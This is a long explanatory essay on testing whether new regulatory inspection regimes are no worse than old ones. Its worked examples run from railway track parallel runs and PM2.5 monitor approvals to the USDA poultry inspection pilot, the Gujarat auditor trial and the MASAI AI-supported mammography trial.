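Drug regulators have thought about this longest. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the benefit over a placebo that the old drug can be relied on to provide, usually a cautious estimate from earlier trials. M2 is the largest part of that benefit that doctors would accept losing, and it can't exceed M1. If earlier trials show that a heart drug prevents at least 6 deaths per 100 patients, M1 is 6. Trials of heart drugs have often set M2 at half of M1, which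 here would be 3. Without the first step, a new drug could pass while being no better than a placebo.

Inspection regimes fit this scheme badly. Their M1 would be the harm that the old regime prevents compared with no inspection at all, and regulators seldom know it, because they don't stop inspecting railways or slaughterhouses to measure it. That leaves the second step, which is to judge how much loss of protection is tolerable and in return for what. The regulator should make that judgement before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to pick a margin that the new regime meets.

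A margin also looks smaller when expressed as a drop in the detection rate than as a rise in missed problems. If detection falls from 90% to 85%, misses rise from 10 in 100 to 15, an increase of half. If it starts at 99%, the same 5-point drop raises misses sixfold, from 1 in 100 to 6.

Garattini and Bertelé (2007) put the objection most strongly in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests*. They argue that patients in such trials risk a worse treatment without any promise of a better one. The argument also applies to people who live beside a railway line, though it doesn't rule out every margin. A small loss can be worth accepting if the new regime frees inspectors to find more serious problems elsewhere. But the applicant should then have to show that the inspectors will do that work, because otherwise the firm saves money by leaving the public less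 safe.

### Small losses that add up

A margin that is reasonable once can be dangerous when regulators apply it repeatedly. Suppose a regime detects 90% of defects, and each replacement may detect up to 5 percentage points fewer than the regime it replaces. After five changes, detection could fall to 65% and misses could rise from 10 in 100 to 35, even though every change passed its test. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep.

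Detection is unlikely to fall as far as 65%, because a regime that really loses the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing each time. Smaller losses are a more realistic worry. A new regime that loses 2 points will usually pass a large study, and five such changes in a row would lower detection to 80%, with twice as many misses as at the start.

The remedy is to compare every new regime with the same fixed original. If the original detected 90% of defects and the margin is 5 points, no later regime may fall below 85%, however many changes have been made. Adding up the results of successive studies won't establish this, because their uncertainties accumulate. With 757 defects per regime, each study has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, and the combined result of five studies has an uncertainty of nearly 7 points, which is more than the margin. The regulator therefore has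 to keep the original available for direct comparison, for example by running it at a few sites or by storing a set of known defects for testing each successor.

The four legal standards protect against this drift to different degrees. The aviation standard protects best, because it compares a new design with what the regulation was meant to achieve, not with the last design that received an exception. State meat inspection follows the current federal programme, so if federal inspection weakens, state inspection may weaken too. The French principle allows the existing system as the reference, which resets the baseline at every change, but the decree on metros and trams also requires promoters to take account of advances in technical standards. That requirement pushes the baseline upwards. It also answers the main objection to keeping the original regime as a fixed baseline, that a regime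 from decades ago may be a poor guide to what is achievable now. The American waiver standard names no baseline, so no one could measure the drift.

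## What does running both regimes side by side show?

Once the old regime stops, it produces no more results to compare with the new regime's. One remedy is parallel running, in which a regulator keeps the old regime going for a while and applies both regimes to the same items or places over the same period, so that each has two results to compare.

A side-by-side trial might cover 1,000 sections of railway track, with one team inspecting them all under the old regime and another under the new one, a few hours apart. Nobody repairs anything between the two inspections, because that would leave fewer defects for the second team to find. Defects too dangerous to leave need a special rule, such as calling in the second team before the repair crew starts. The teams take turns going first, because the first team's chalk marks can show the second where to look. The organisers keep each team's results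 from the other until both have reported. An inspector who knows that the other team has flagged a section will look harder there, which makes the two regimes seem to agree more than they do.

Where the teams disagree, someone who doesn't know which team flagged the section measures it with a third method, the reference standard. Suppose the old regime found 80 real defects and the new one found 90, with 72 on both lists.

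| | New regime found it | New regime missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime found it | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old regime missed it | 18 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 90 | unknown | unknown |

Only the 26 defects that one regime found and the other missed help to rank the regimes, since both found the other 72. The new regime alone found 18 of the 26, and the old regime alone found 8. If the regimes were equally good at finding defects, each of the 26 would be equally likely to fall to either one. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of about 0.08 for a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8. This is above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the regulator can't yet claim that the new regime is better.

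The organisers need to record which defects each team found, because the totals alone don't determine the result. If the regimes had found 80 and 90 defects with 79 in common, the disagreements would have split 11 to 1, and the probability would have been about 0.006.

### Estimating what both regimes missed

Without the number of defects that both regimes missed, nobody can calculate either one's sensitivity. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. The method, called capture-recapture, works for defects too. The old regime found 72 of the new regime's 90 defects, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all defects, then its 80 finds are 80% of the total:

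total = 80 × 90 / 72 = 100

The two teams found 98 different defects between them (72 + 8 + 18), so by this estimate there were 2 that neither team found. The old regime's sensitivity is 80% and the new regime's is 90%.

With a total of 100 defects, the regulator can also test for non-inferiority. A 95% confidence interval for the new regime's share of the 26 disagreements runs from 48% to 86%. The new regime's sensitivity is therefore between 1 percentage point lower and 19 points higher than the old one's. If the regulator set a margin of 5 points in advance, the new regime passes, even though the same data do not show that it is better.

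The estimate of 100 assumes that a defect found by one regime is no easier for the other to find than one the first regime missed. This is usually false, because some defects are easier for both regimes to find. Suppose the track has 50 defects that anybody would notice and 50 hard ones, of which each regime finds 40% independently of the other. Each regime then finds 70, and they have 58 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 84, which implies that both regimes missed two or three defects, but both actually missed the same 18. The estimate is too low because the easy defects increase the overlap.

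A parallel run is much better at comparing two regimes than at establishing how good either one is, because defects that neither method can detect don't appear in the data. If the 1,000 sections also contained 50 deep cracks that neither team could detect, the table would be the same. The new regime would still have found 10 more defects than the old one and would still be non-inferior, but its true sensitivity would be 60% instead of 90%.

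### Treating the old regime as the truth

Many comparisons leave out the third method and score the new regime against the old one, which can make a better test look worse. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sections are defective, and that the old regime flags 80 of them along with 10 sound ones. A perfect new instrument flags exactly the 100 defective sections. Scored against the old regime, it appears to miss 10 of 90 defects and raise 20 false alarms. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 89%, whereas a copy of the old regime that repeated all its mistakes would score 100%.

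The American rules for measuring lead in the air require a laboratory to check the reference method before using it to judge a new one. According to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the laboratory must use the reference method to analyse three audit samples that contain known amounts of lead. If the result for any sample is wrong by more than 5%, the laboratory has to find the cause and repeat the work.

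One shortcut is to score the new regime against the old one and apply the third method only where they disagree. This biases the scores upwards. Suppose the 80 and 90 in the worked example were unverified flags. Measured against the old regime, the new one's sensitivity is 72 out of 80, or 90%. If the third method were a coin toss, it would confirm about 9 of the new regime's 18 extra flags and dismiss about 4 of the 8 that only the old regime raised. The new regime would then have 81 finds out of 85, or 95%. Even a worthless check improves the score, because re-examining a disagreement can only turn an apparent mistake into a success. The mistakes that might lower the score are among the items on which both regimes agree, which this practice leaves unchecked.

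If the third method is accurate, settling the disagreements shows which regime found more real defects, because any error in the items both regimes flagged affects both equally. To estimate the sensitivities, the organisers also have to check a random sample of the agreements. The items both regimes passed, 902 in the worked example, take the most work to check. A team that measured 300 of them at random and found no defects still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that both regimes had missed seven defects.

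Sometimes no reference standard exists, or it costs too much to use. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without assuming that either is correct. Both tests are applied to two populations with different shares of defective items, such as a busy main line and a quiet branch line. Each line yields a table of four counts, three of which are free to vary because the total is fixed. Two lines therefore supply six numbers for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of defective sections on each line. One line alone would supply three numbers for five unknowns. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true class of each item, defective or sound, stays hidden.

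The model assumes that each test is equally accurate on both lines and that the two tests' errors are independent. If both instruments fail on wet rail, they will miss the same defects, and an analyst will mistake their agreement for accuracy. With six numbers and six unknowns, the analyst has no data left to check these assumptions. A third line would add three numbers and only one unknown, so the analyst could check whether the model fits. But a model that fits can still be wrong about defects that neither test detects.

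### Particle monitors that read too high

The United States has used parallel running for decades to approve instruments that measure fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5. The reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and technicians weigh the filter before and after. A manufacturer who wants states to use a different instrument for regulatory purposes must run it beside the reference method.

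CustomsMobile's *Table C-4 to Subpart C of Part 53* requires a continuous monitor to be tested at a minimum of four sites, with three of the new instruments and three reference samplers at each. Having three reference samplers shows how much the old method's own measurements vary. The sites must differ in climate and pollution: one in the Los Angeles basin or California's Central Valley, one in a cold, dusty western city, one in the Midwest and one in the humid Northeast or mid-Atlantic. Code of Federal Regulations' *Table C-5 to Subpart C of Part 53* also requires both a winter and a summer campaign at the California site. The air intakes must be at the same height and within four metres of each other, and all the instruments must sample at the same time.

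The manufacturer then plots the new readings against the reference readings. The slope and intercept of the best-fitting line must stay within set limits, and so must the correlation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) set the minimum correlation for continuous monitors at 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much the concentrations varied. The limits on slope and intercept are needed because a high correlation doesn't rule out bias. An instrument that always read exactly 20% too high would still have a correlation of 1.

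In July 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the Teledyne T640, which estimates the mass of particles from the light they scatter. State agencies liked it because it gave continuous readings and needed less maintenance. They had about 30 in 2017 and about 400 in 2023. According to EPA (2024), the agencies reported early on that it read about 20% higher than reference samplers at the same sites, and that the gap was larger where there was smoke from fires.

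It isn't clear why the approval tests didn't catch this. The limits may have been too loose. The NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026) quotes a 2022 suggestion by EPA's scientific advisers that the agency might revise the criteria for acceptable bias. The four required test sites also can't represent a whole country, and none of them has to have wildfire smoke.

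State agencies had kept reference samplers running beside some of the new monitors after approval, and the paired readings revealed the error. Teledyne used those readings to work out a correction, which EPA approved in April 2023. In May 2024 EPA applied it to all T640 data back to 2017 and kept the original readings in its database. The agency found that many more sites now met its bias limits.

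The correction wasn't enough for the states. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental regulator, compared 68,096 pairs of corrected T640 and reference readings from 217 sites across the country and found that the T640 still read more than 10% high at many of them. Multiplying every raw reading by about 0.81 instead left only a few sites with errors that large, although Georgia had arrived at a single factor by studying its own sites over much of the same period. A 10% error matters because the annual limit is now 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre. A town with an average of 8.5 by the reference method would show 9.35 on a monitor that reads 10% high, and would fail.

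The NR3 Coalition represents manufacturers who pay for pollution controls, so it has an interest in lower readings. Its petition asks EPA to stop using T640 data in costly decisions. That could give the agency grounds to delay enforcing the 2024 limit, according to *Industry group asks EPA to stall soot standard* (Reilly, 2026). But state regulators report the same bias. AAPCA's *RFC 26002* (2026), a letter from an association of state and local air agencies, explains that EPA's approval is generally their only assurance that an instrument's readings are comparable. Some agencies are now discarding T640 data and moving to other instruments. EPA's *RFC 26002* (2026), the agency's page for the petition, listed no reply as of its last update in March.

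Georgia also used parallel running to look for a cause of the T640's bias. The T640 dries the incoming air, and its manual sets the humidity control at 35%. At a site in Macon, the state ran a reference sampler beside two T640s, one set at 35% and the other at 5%. From January to July 2025, the first read 14.6% high and the second 15.0% low. Georgia has since tried 20% at the same site, and the preliminary results show less bias.

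There is also a dispute about what the new monitor should match. EPA uses a separate set of portable reference samplers for audits, and the T640's bias is smaller against those than against the samplers that states run every day. Some of the apparent error may therefore lie in the states' samplers. Georgia argues that the T640 should still match the states' samplers. The health studies behind the legal limit mostly used readings from such samplers, so if those read 10% low, the limit is also 10% too low, and a perfectly accurate monitor would fail towns whose air was meant to be acceptable.

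This is a good argument, and it qualifies the warning against treating the old regime as the truth. If a regulator set a threshold using the old instrument's readings, that threshold includes the instrument's errors, so a more accurate replacement needs either a correction or a new threshold. Where no such threshold exists, as when inspecting rails for cracks, matching the old regime's errors has no value.

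### A parallel survey that got the headline wrong

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 households a month. In January 1994 its managers introduced a new questionnaire and replaced paper forms with laptops. They expected this to change the results, so they first tried the new method on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, from July 1992 to December 1993.

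Both railway teams inspected the same track, but the two surveys used different households because a family's first answers about its jobs would probably affect its answers to a second interview that week. Any difference between the samples or the staff could be mistaken for an effect of the questionnaire.

Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, compared unemployment rates for 1993. The rate was 7.3% in the parallel survey, which used the new method, and 6.8% in the official one, so the new method seemed to add half a percentage point. They suggested reasons for the difference, such as new questions that prompted more women and older people to mention looking for work.

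In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched the official survey to the new method and, until May, switched the parallel sample back to the old one. If the new method had added half a point to the unemployment rate, the parallel survey should then have shown lower unemployment than the official survey, but it continued to show higher unemployment.

Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, used this exchange to separate two effects. Let M be the effect of the new method and P the effect of being in the parallel survey, whatever the method. Then the parallel survey's rate minus the official rate should be

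P + M before January 1994, and P − M after it.

They estimated M at 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and P at 0.41 points. Those figures imply a gap of about 0.49 points before the exchange and 0.33 after it. A separate estimate of the effect of the change, from payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, was also about 0.08 points.

Nobody knows for certain what made the parallel survey different. Supervisors said in focus groups that its interviewers had fewer households each, which gave them more time to pursue people who hadn't answered. Its supervisors also had more time to deal with problems. The interviewers and families may have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment. Before the exchange, the statisticians had reweighted the two samples to make them comparable and had found nothing in the sample design to explain the gap.

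The parallel survey was still useful. It had suggested that the new method would raise the measured share of women in work by 0.7 points, and the later estimate was 0.84. Polivka and Miller also found that the new method raised measured unemployment among men aged 65 and over by 69%. But without the exchange, the Bureau would have kept believing that its new questionnaire added half a point to national unemployment, and analysts would have over-adjusted decades of earlier figures.

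The later estimate assumes that each method worked the same way before and after the exchange. Dippo, Kostanich and Polivka, in *Effects of Methodological Change in the Current Population Survey*, give reasons for caution. The decision to continue the parallel survey came so late that the organisers had to hire and train almost 65% of its staff in under two months. They also note that, despite thousands of interviews, the comparison had only one survey operation for each method. More households would have reduced the sampling error but would not have changed how the staff worked. They advise making the parallel survey as similar as possible to the main one, including in the training, experience and management of interviewers.

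The Bureau of Labor Statistics now wants to run another parallel survey, because it plans to let people answer online. Its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) proposes surveying 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, nearly four times the sample used in the 1990s. With two months of data, the survey could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate. It would again have its own interviewers and supervisors, so that it doesn't take staff away from the official survey. That precaution is sensible, but separate staff may well have caused the misleading result in 1993. The published timeline doesn't include exchanging methods between the two samples, and a larger sample can't make up for that omission.

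### Bank models that did not yet count

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their assets, with risky loans weighted more heavily than safe ones. Regulators traditionally set these weights, but under rules that took effect in 2008, the largest American banks were to calculate them partly with their own models. According to a joint statement by the regulators (OCC, 2008), a bank had to adopt a plan, complete a satisfactory parallel run and then go through transitional periods.

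The rule in eCFR requires a bank to complete a parallel run of at least four consecutive calendar quarters before using the new calculation, and to meet the qualification requirements to its regulator's satisfaction during that time. Banks under the Federal Reserve must also report their capital ratios to it every quarter, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. Once the supervisor accepts the run, the bank must use the new approach, according to vLex's *Regulatory Capital Rules*. CustomsMobile's *Ongoing qualification* adds that the bank must keep meeting the requirements and tell the Federal Reserve about any change to its systems that materially alters the result.

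Both calculations cover the same bank in the same quarter, so the pairing is better than in the labour survey, but there is no third measure to check them against. If a bank's model produces a capital requirement 10% lower than the old weights do, the model may be measuring the risks more accurately or underestimating them. Only heavy losses would reveal which, and four quarters will usually pass without a recession. A satisfactory run is therefore weak evidence that the new requirement is enough. It is good evidence that the bank can operate the new system and produce figures on time, and it shows the regulator in advance how far capital requirements will move.

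### What the old regime hides while it is still running

Running two regimes in parallel costs at least as much as running each of them separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the cost of its whole modernisation plan, including the parallel survey, at about $60 million a year. Georgia now operates filter samplers at almost all its T640 sites and compares the filter measurements with the legal limit, so it has lost much of the saving that made the T640 attractive. Parallel runs tend to be short because of the cost. The most informative part of the labour survey experiment lasted five months and ended for lack of money.

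A short run can miss a season or a rare event, and chance affects its results more. In single months of 1993, the difference between the two unemployment rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so a one-month run could have produced almost any estimate in that range. People may also work more carefully for a few months than they will for years.

Even a long and well-run comparison doesn't test the new regime on its own, because the old one can still catch what the new one misses. Banks in a parallel run still hold the capital that the old weights require. On railways that tested automatic inspection without reducing visual inspections, inspectors could still find the broken ties that the vehicles don't measure. Accident records from such a period therefore reflect both regimes together. In the worked example, the two teams together leave 2 of the 100 defects in the track. Once the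 old regime stops, the new one leaves 10, which is half as many as the old regime left on its own but five times as many as during the parallel run.

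## What can a trial at some sites show?

In a trial at some sites, the regulator switches a few plants or clinics to the new regime and observes the results. This tests the new regime without the old one in place to catch what the new one misses.

American slaughterhouses began one of the longest such trials in 1998. It led to national rules for poultry in 2014 and for hogs in 2019, and critics still dispute what it proved.

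### Plant staff take over the sorting

In a traditional chicken plant, federal inspectors stand at fixed points on the slaughter line and examine every carcass, with each inspector checking about 35 birds a minute. They decide which birds to condemn, which to trim and which to pass. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the pilot, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), the plant's own employees did this first sorting. HACCP stands for hazard analysis and critical control points, a method in which the firm identifies where contamination is likely and controls it there. FSIS's *HACCP-Based-Inspection Models Project* gives the aims as safer food and better use of inspectors, who could leave the line and check the rest of the plant.

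The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2001 review, *Food Safety*, reports that USDA said it would propose the change nationally if the new regime performed at least as well as traditional inspection.

A contractor, the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), measured the old regime first. At each of 16 volunteer chicken plants, its veterinarians examined about 2,000 carcasses that federal inspectors had already passed and recorded the defects the inspectors had missed. The plants then switched to the new regime, and after their employees had practised the new work, RTI returned for five or six weeks to measure again. Five plants dropped out between the two phases, leaving 11 with results from both.

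The new regime also changed during the pilot. The original design removed all inspectors from fixed positions, and the inspectors' union sued in April 1998. In June 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law requires government inspectors, not plant employees, to judge each carcass. FSIS then put one inspector back at the end of each chicken line, and RTI had to collect its data on the new regime again. The courts accepted the revised design, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2013).

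The first published results came from eight chicken plants. In *Traditional versus hazard analysis and critical control point-based inspection* (2001), Cates, Anderson and colleagues concluded that the new regime was equivalent to the old one and in some ways superior.

### Seven standards and two sets of figures

FSIS set seven standards for defects on carcasses that had passed inspection. For five quality defects, it ranked the 16 plants' baseline results and adopted the 12th best, so that a quarter of the plants would have to improve. For the two defects that threaten food safety, it allowed none. Both RTI and FSIS's own inspectors measured the plants against these standards. The last column below shows how many of RTI's 11 plants improved, stayed the same or got worse under the new regime.

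| Defect | Carcasses allowed to have it | Plants meeting the standard, RTI data (of 11) | Plants meeting the standard, FSIS data (of 10) | Better / same / worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections such as septicaemia | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 / 10 / 0 |
| Visible faeces | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 7 / 0 |
| Animal diseases | 1.7% | 11 | 9 | 5 / 5 / 1 |
| Bruises and sores | 52.5% | 11 | 10 | 5 / 3 / 3 |
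| Undigested food | 18.6% | 9 | 9 | 4 / 1 / 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 80.0% | 3 | 10 | 3 / 1 / 7 |
| Leftover digestive tissue | 20.8% | 6 | 10 | 4 / 1 / 6 |

Neither FSIS nor RTI found a plant that met all seven standards, but FSIS found that seven of its ten plants met six, while RTI found that only three of 11 did. The two sets of figures differed most on feathers. FSIS officials pointed out that their inspectors had examined more carcasses over a longer period, but agreed that the gap needed investigating. Food Engineering's *HACCP models project showing improvements in food safety* reported the boldest claim for the pilot, a 99.9% fall in safety defects, which also came from FSIS's data. RTI's data are the safer guide because FSIS was evaluating a change that it wanted to make.

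Meeting the standards was also a different test from the one USDA had announced. A plant that started among the best could get worse and still match the 12th-best baseline. Most plants failed the zero standard for faeces under both regimes. The last column is closer to the announced test, and its results are mixed. Neither safety defect became significantly more common at any plant, but for three of the quality defects, more plants got worse than improved. USDA replied that such defects rarely make anyone ill and that plants can remove them later.

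RTI also tested for bacteria, and Salmonella results were worse at five of the 11 plants and better at two. In all these comparisons, "same" means only that GAO found no statistically significant change.

### What else changed at the plants

The pilot had no control group, that is, no similar plants that stayed on the old regime and were measured in the same way. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of the new regime from the effects of the many other changes at the plants. Most managers told GAO that after the baseline they had added brushes, water washes or antimicrobial rinses, and some had modified the machines that gut the birds.

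RTI counted the defects that remained after inspection, and that number depends on how dirty the birds were beforehand. Suppose 100 birds in 1,000 used to arrive with faeces on them and federal inspectors caught 85, leaving 15. New washes cut the number arriving dirty to 40, and the plant's sorters catch 28 of those, leaving 12. The meat is cleaner, but the sorters catch only 70% of dirty birds, while the inspectors caught 85%. If the plant had added the washes and kept the inspectors, only 6 dirty birds would have got through.

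Season could also distort the results. Salmonella varies over the year, but RTI sampled for bacteria for only six weeks at each plant and took no samples anywhere between January and April.

FSIS could have created a control group. It could have kept measuring the five plants that dropped out, or picked some volunteers at random to stay on the old regime, but officials thought it unfair to exclude volunteers from the new one. Managers of two large plants offered to run half their slaughter lines under each regime, so both regimes would have had the same flocks, weather and washes. FSIS refused because it thought two systems in one plant would be too difficult to run, and both plants withdrew.

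FSIS had no power to compel plants to take part, so it relied on volunteers. Managers who expect to do well under a new regime are more likely to volunteer for it, so the results probably make the regime look better than it is. The 11 plants made up about 6% of the country's 186 young-chicken plants and included none of the 13 very small ones. GAO estimated that generalising to the whole industry with a margin of error of 5 percentage points would have required 125 randomly selected plants.

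The routine inspection records had a different weakness, which was that inspectors checked 80 carcasses per line per shift after the switch instead of 20. Citations for faecal contamination rose at several plants. The fourfold increase in checks explains some of that rise, but it can't easily explain why citations at one plant rose more than twentyfold.

### The case for the pilot

USDA mainly answered that it had been testing a whole system and had never meant to compare one group of sorters with another. Once plants were free of federal control of the line, they were supposed to find problems and buy equipment to fix them.

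Hargis, Curtis and colleagues accepted this argument and judged the design valid in *Review of the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, which FSIS commissioned in 2002. They agreed that a side-by-side comparison within plants would have produced valuable data. But each time a plant found a useful improvement, it would have had to either copy it on the old lines, which would spoil the comparison, or knowingly leave those lines worse. They also noted that plants of the sizes in the pilot slaughter nearly 90% of the country's federally inspected chickens. In RTI's data, they found that the average score for visible faeces had fallen almost fivefold, while the three quality defects that worsened had risen by 10%, 15% and 44%.

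RTI found Salmonella on more carcasses after the switch (9.2%) than before it (4.6%). The reviewers attributed the increase to season or chance because they could think of no way for the new regime to cause it. Later FSIS tests gave this explanation some support, finding Salmonella on 8.2% of samples from 21 pilot plants and 8.0% from 21 traditional ones, but FSIS hadn't told the reviewers how it chose those plants. The reviewers concluded that the new regime was probably not increasing Salmonella, and that there was no evidence it was reducing it.

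A control group is still needed, even though the whole-system argument is reasonable, because plants could also install washes under traditional inspection. GAO pointed out that USDA did not know how many of the roughly 175 plants outside the pilot had done so. If most of them had, the old regime would have improved too, and the new one should have had to match that improvement.

### From the pilot to national rules

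The pilot continued for more than another decade. In 2011 FSIS evaluated it at 20 chicken plants and concluded that the new regime was at least equivalent to the old. GAO found two main weaknesses in this evaluation. One was that FSIS used data from only two periods of about two years each, at the start of the pilot and around 2010, to show how the pilot plants had performed over time. The records for the years in between were on paper at the plants, and FSIS thought compiling them would take too much work.

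FSIS had also compared the pilot plants with 64 similar plants outside the pilot, which was an improvement on 2001. Salmonella was significantly less common at the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in the next two years. The set of plants FSIS sampled changed from year to year, and officials couldn't say how many plants each year's figures covered.

FSIS never completed an evaluation of the five turkey plants, because five were too few to reveal much. It still proposed a rule for both chickens and turkeys in 2012, arguing that the slaughter processes were similar. But it tested chickens by rinsing the whole bird and turkeys by wiping parts of the carcass with a sponge, and it had acknowledged that the sampling method affects the result.

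In *Full Disclosure* (2013), USDA replied that inspectors found faeces about half as often at pilot plants as at other plants, even though they checked four times as often, and that Salmonella was 20% less common. USDA expected the new regime to prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year. These figures are encouraging, but they compare plants that volunteered with plants that didn't, and the volunteers may have been cleaner from the start.

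The poultry rule of August 2014 made the new regime optional and, as GAO noted, dropped a proposed increase in line speed for chickens. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2015 because the group hadn't plausibly shown that the new regime would substantially increase the risk of illness. The critics faced much the same difficulty as USDA, because the pilot had produced too little evidence to prove harm either.

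The hog pilot covered five of about 600 plants. FSIS concluded in 2014 that their food safety results were comparable with those of other plants. According to *Quantitative Bio-Mapping of Salmonella and Indicator Organisms at Different Stages*, the final rule in 2019 drew on more than 15 years of the pilot's data. The rule let plants set their own line speeds, but in 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down that part because USDA had not considered worker safety.

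In February 2026 USDA tried again, proposing to remove the speed limit for hog plants under the new regime and to raise the limit for chickens from 140 to 175 birds a minute. USDA cited decades of data in its announcement, which appears in Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026). The proposals would also end the annual worker safety statements required of plants, according to Food Engineering's *USDA Considers Proposals to Update Line Speed Rules* (2026). They were still proposals in May, when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported on them in *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026).

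The pilot's seven standards all concerned carcasses, so meeting them doesn't show that workers are safe. A union official quoted in The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* accuses USDA of ignoring its own recent study, which found that 81% of the poultry workers evaluated were at high risk of muscle and joint disorders.

### What random assignment adds

If FSIS had chosen eight of its 16 volunteer plants at random to switch, a manager's enthusiasm could not have affected which group a plant joined. If the whole industry was buying washes, both groups would have bought them, and their effect would have cancelled out in the comparison. If plants bought extra washes because of the new regime, only the switched group would have had those, and they would rightly have counted as part of the regime's effect. Random selection would have settled much of the dispute between GAO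 and USDA.

The two groups could still differ by luck, but the draw lets an analyst calculate how likely luck is to produce a gap of a given size. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 plants out of 16. If the new regime made no difference, each plant would have had the same result in either group, so the analyst can work out the gap between the groups for every possible draw. If 300 of those draws give a gap at least as large as the real one, the probability of a gap that large by luck alone is about 2.3%.

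The number of plants in a trial matters more than the number of carcasses. Australia tested a similar change by comparing three volunteer plants with three that kept government inspectors. Even if it had assigned the plants at random, the most favourable result possible would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are only 20 ways to choose three plants from six. Examining thousands more carcasses at each plant would not lower that probability.

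### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Some factories there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

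The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new regime for two years. The audit rules already covered all 473, so the trial did not depend on volunteers. For the 233 factories, the researchers chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other 240 factories continued to hire their own auditors.

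Repeat measurements in both groups served as the reference standard. Under the old regime, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new regime were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new regime responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

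Reported pollution went up while actual pollution went down, so a regulator who had looked only at the auditors' reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The repeat measurements showed that auditors had begun reporting more honestly, and comparison with the control group showed that the new regime, rather than a statewide change, had reduced emissions.

Like the slaughterhouse pilot, this trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. This isn't a problem for a regulator who adopts all the changes, but one who adopts only the random choice of auditors, because it is cheap, would be using an untested regime.

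### Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a regime in which AI software first scores each image for risk. One radiologist then reads the lower-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one regime or the other.

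Lång and colleagues' early results, published in 2023, showed that the new regime reduced the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers. By the end of the trial it had found 338, compared with 262 under the old regime. But the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include the dangerous ones that screening missed. The researchers had to wait two years to count them.

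| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues reported these final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rate of interval cancers under the new regime was 0.88 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so the new regime was non-inferior. The trial did not show that the new regime lowers the rate of interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

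The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. The new regime found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may be slow tumours that would have surfaced later, and finding them early could still help. Others may be harmless, so detecting them raises the sensitivity figure without benefiting anyone. Later screening rounds should help to separate the two, because fewer cancers should turn up next time if the new regime is finding them early.

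Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the slaughterhouse pilot produced. The trial had a control group and a margin chosen beforehand, and it measured something close to actual harm. But it took almost five years from the first screening to the final result, and a clinic that buys such software today may well get a different version.

### After the trial ends

People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Managers in the slaughterhouse pilot had volunteered partly because they hoped to raise productivity, and they knew that USDA would use their results to decide on a national rule. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem if only the sites on the new regime feel that they are being judged. Radiologists in MASAI could see whether they had the software's help, so they may have taken extra care over images that no colleague would check. Longer measurement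 periods and unannounced checks both help.

A national rule also applies to sites that didn't volunteer for the trial. Plants in the pilot chose how to train their sorters, and classroom training ranged from 4 to 80 hours, while Australia required about 600. The pilot plants had a reason to train people well, but a plant that switches to the new regime mainly to run its line faster may do the minimum. In 2013, all 11 of the industry, labour, consumer and animal welfare groups that GAO interviewed pointed out that FSIS still didn't require or standardise this training.

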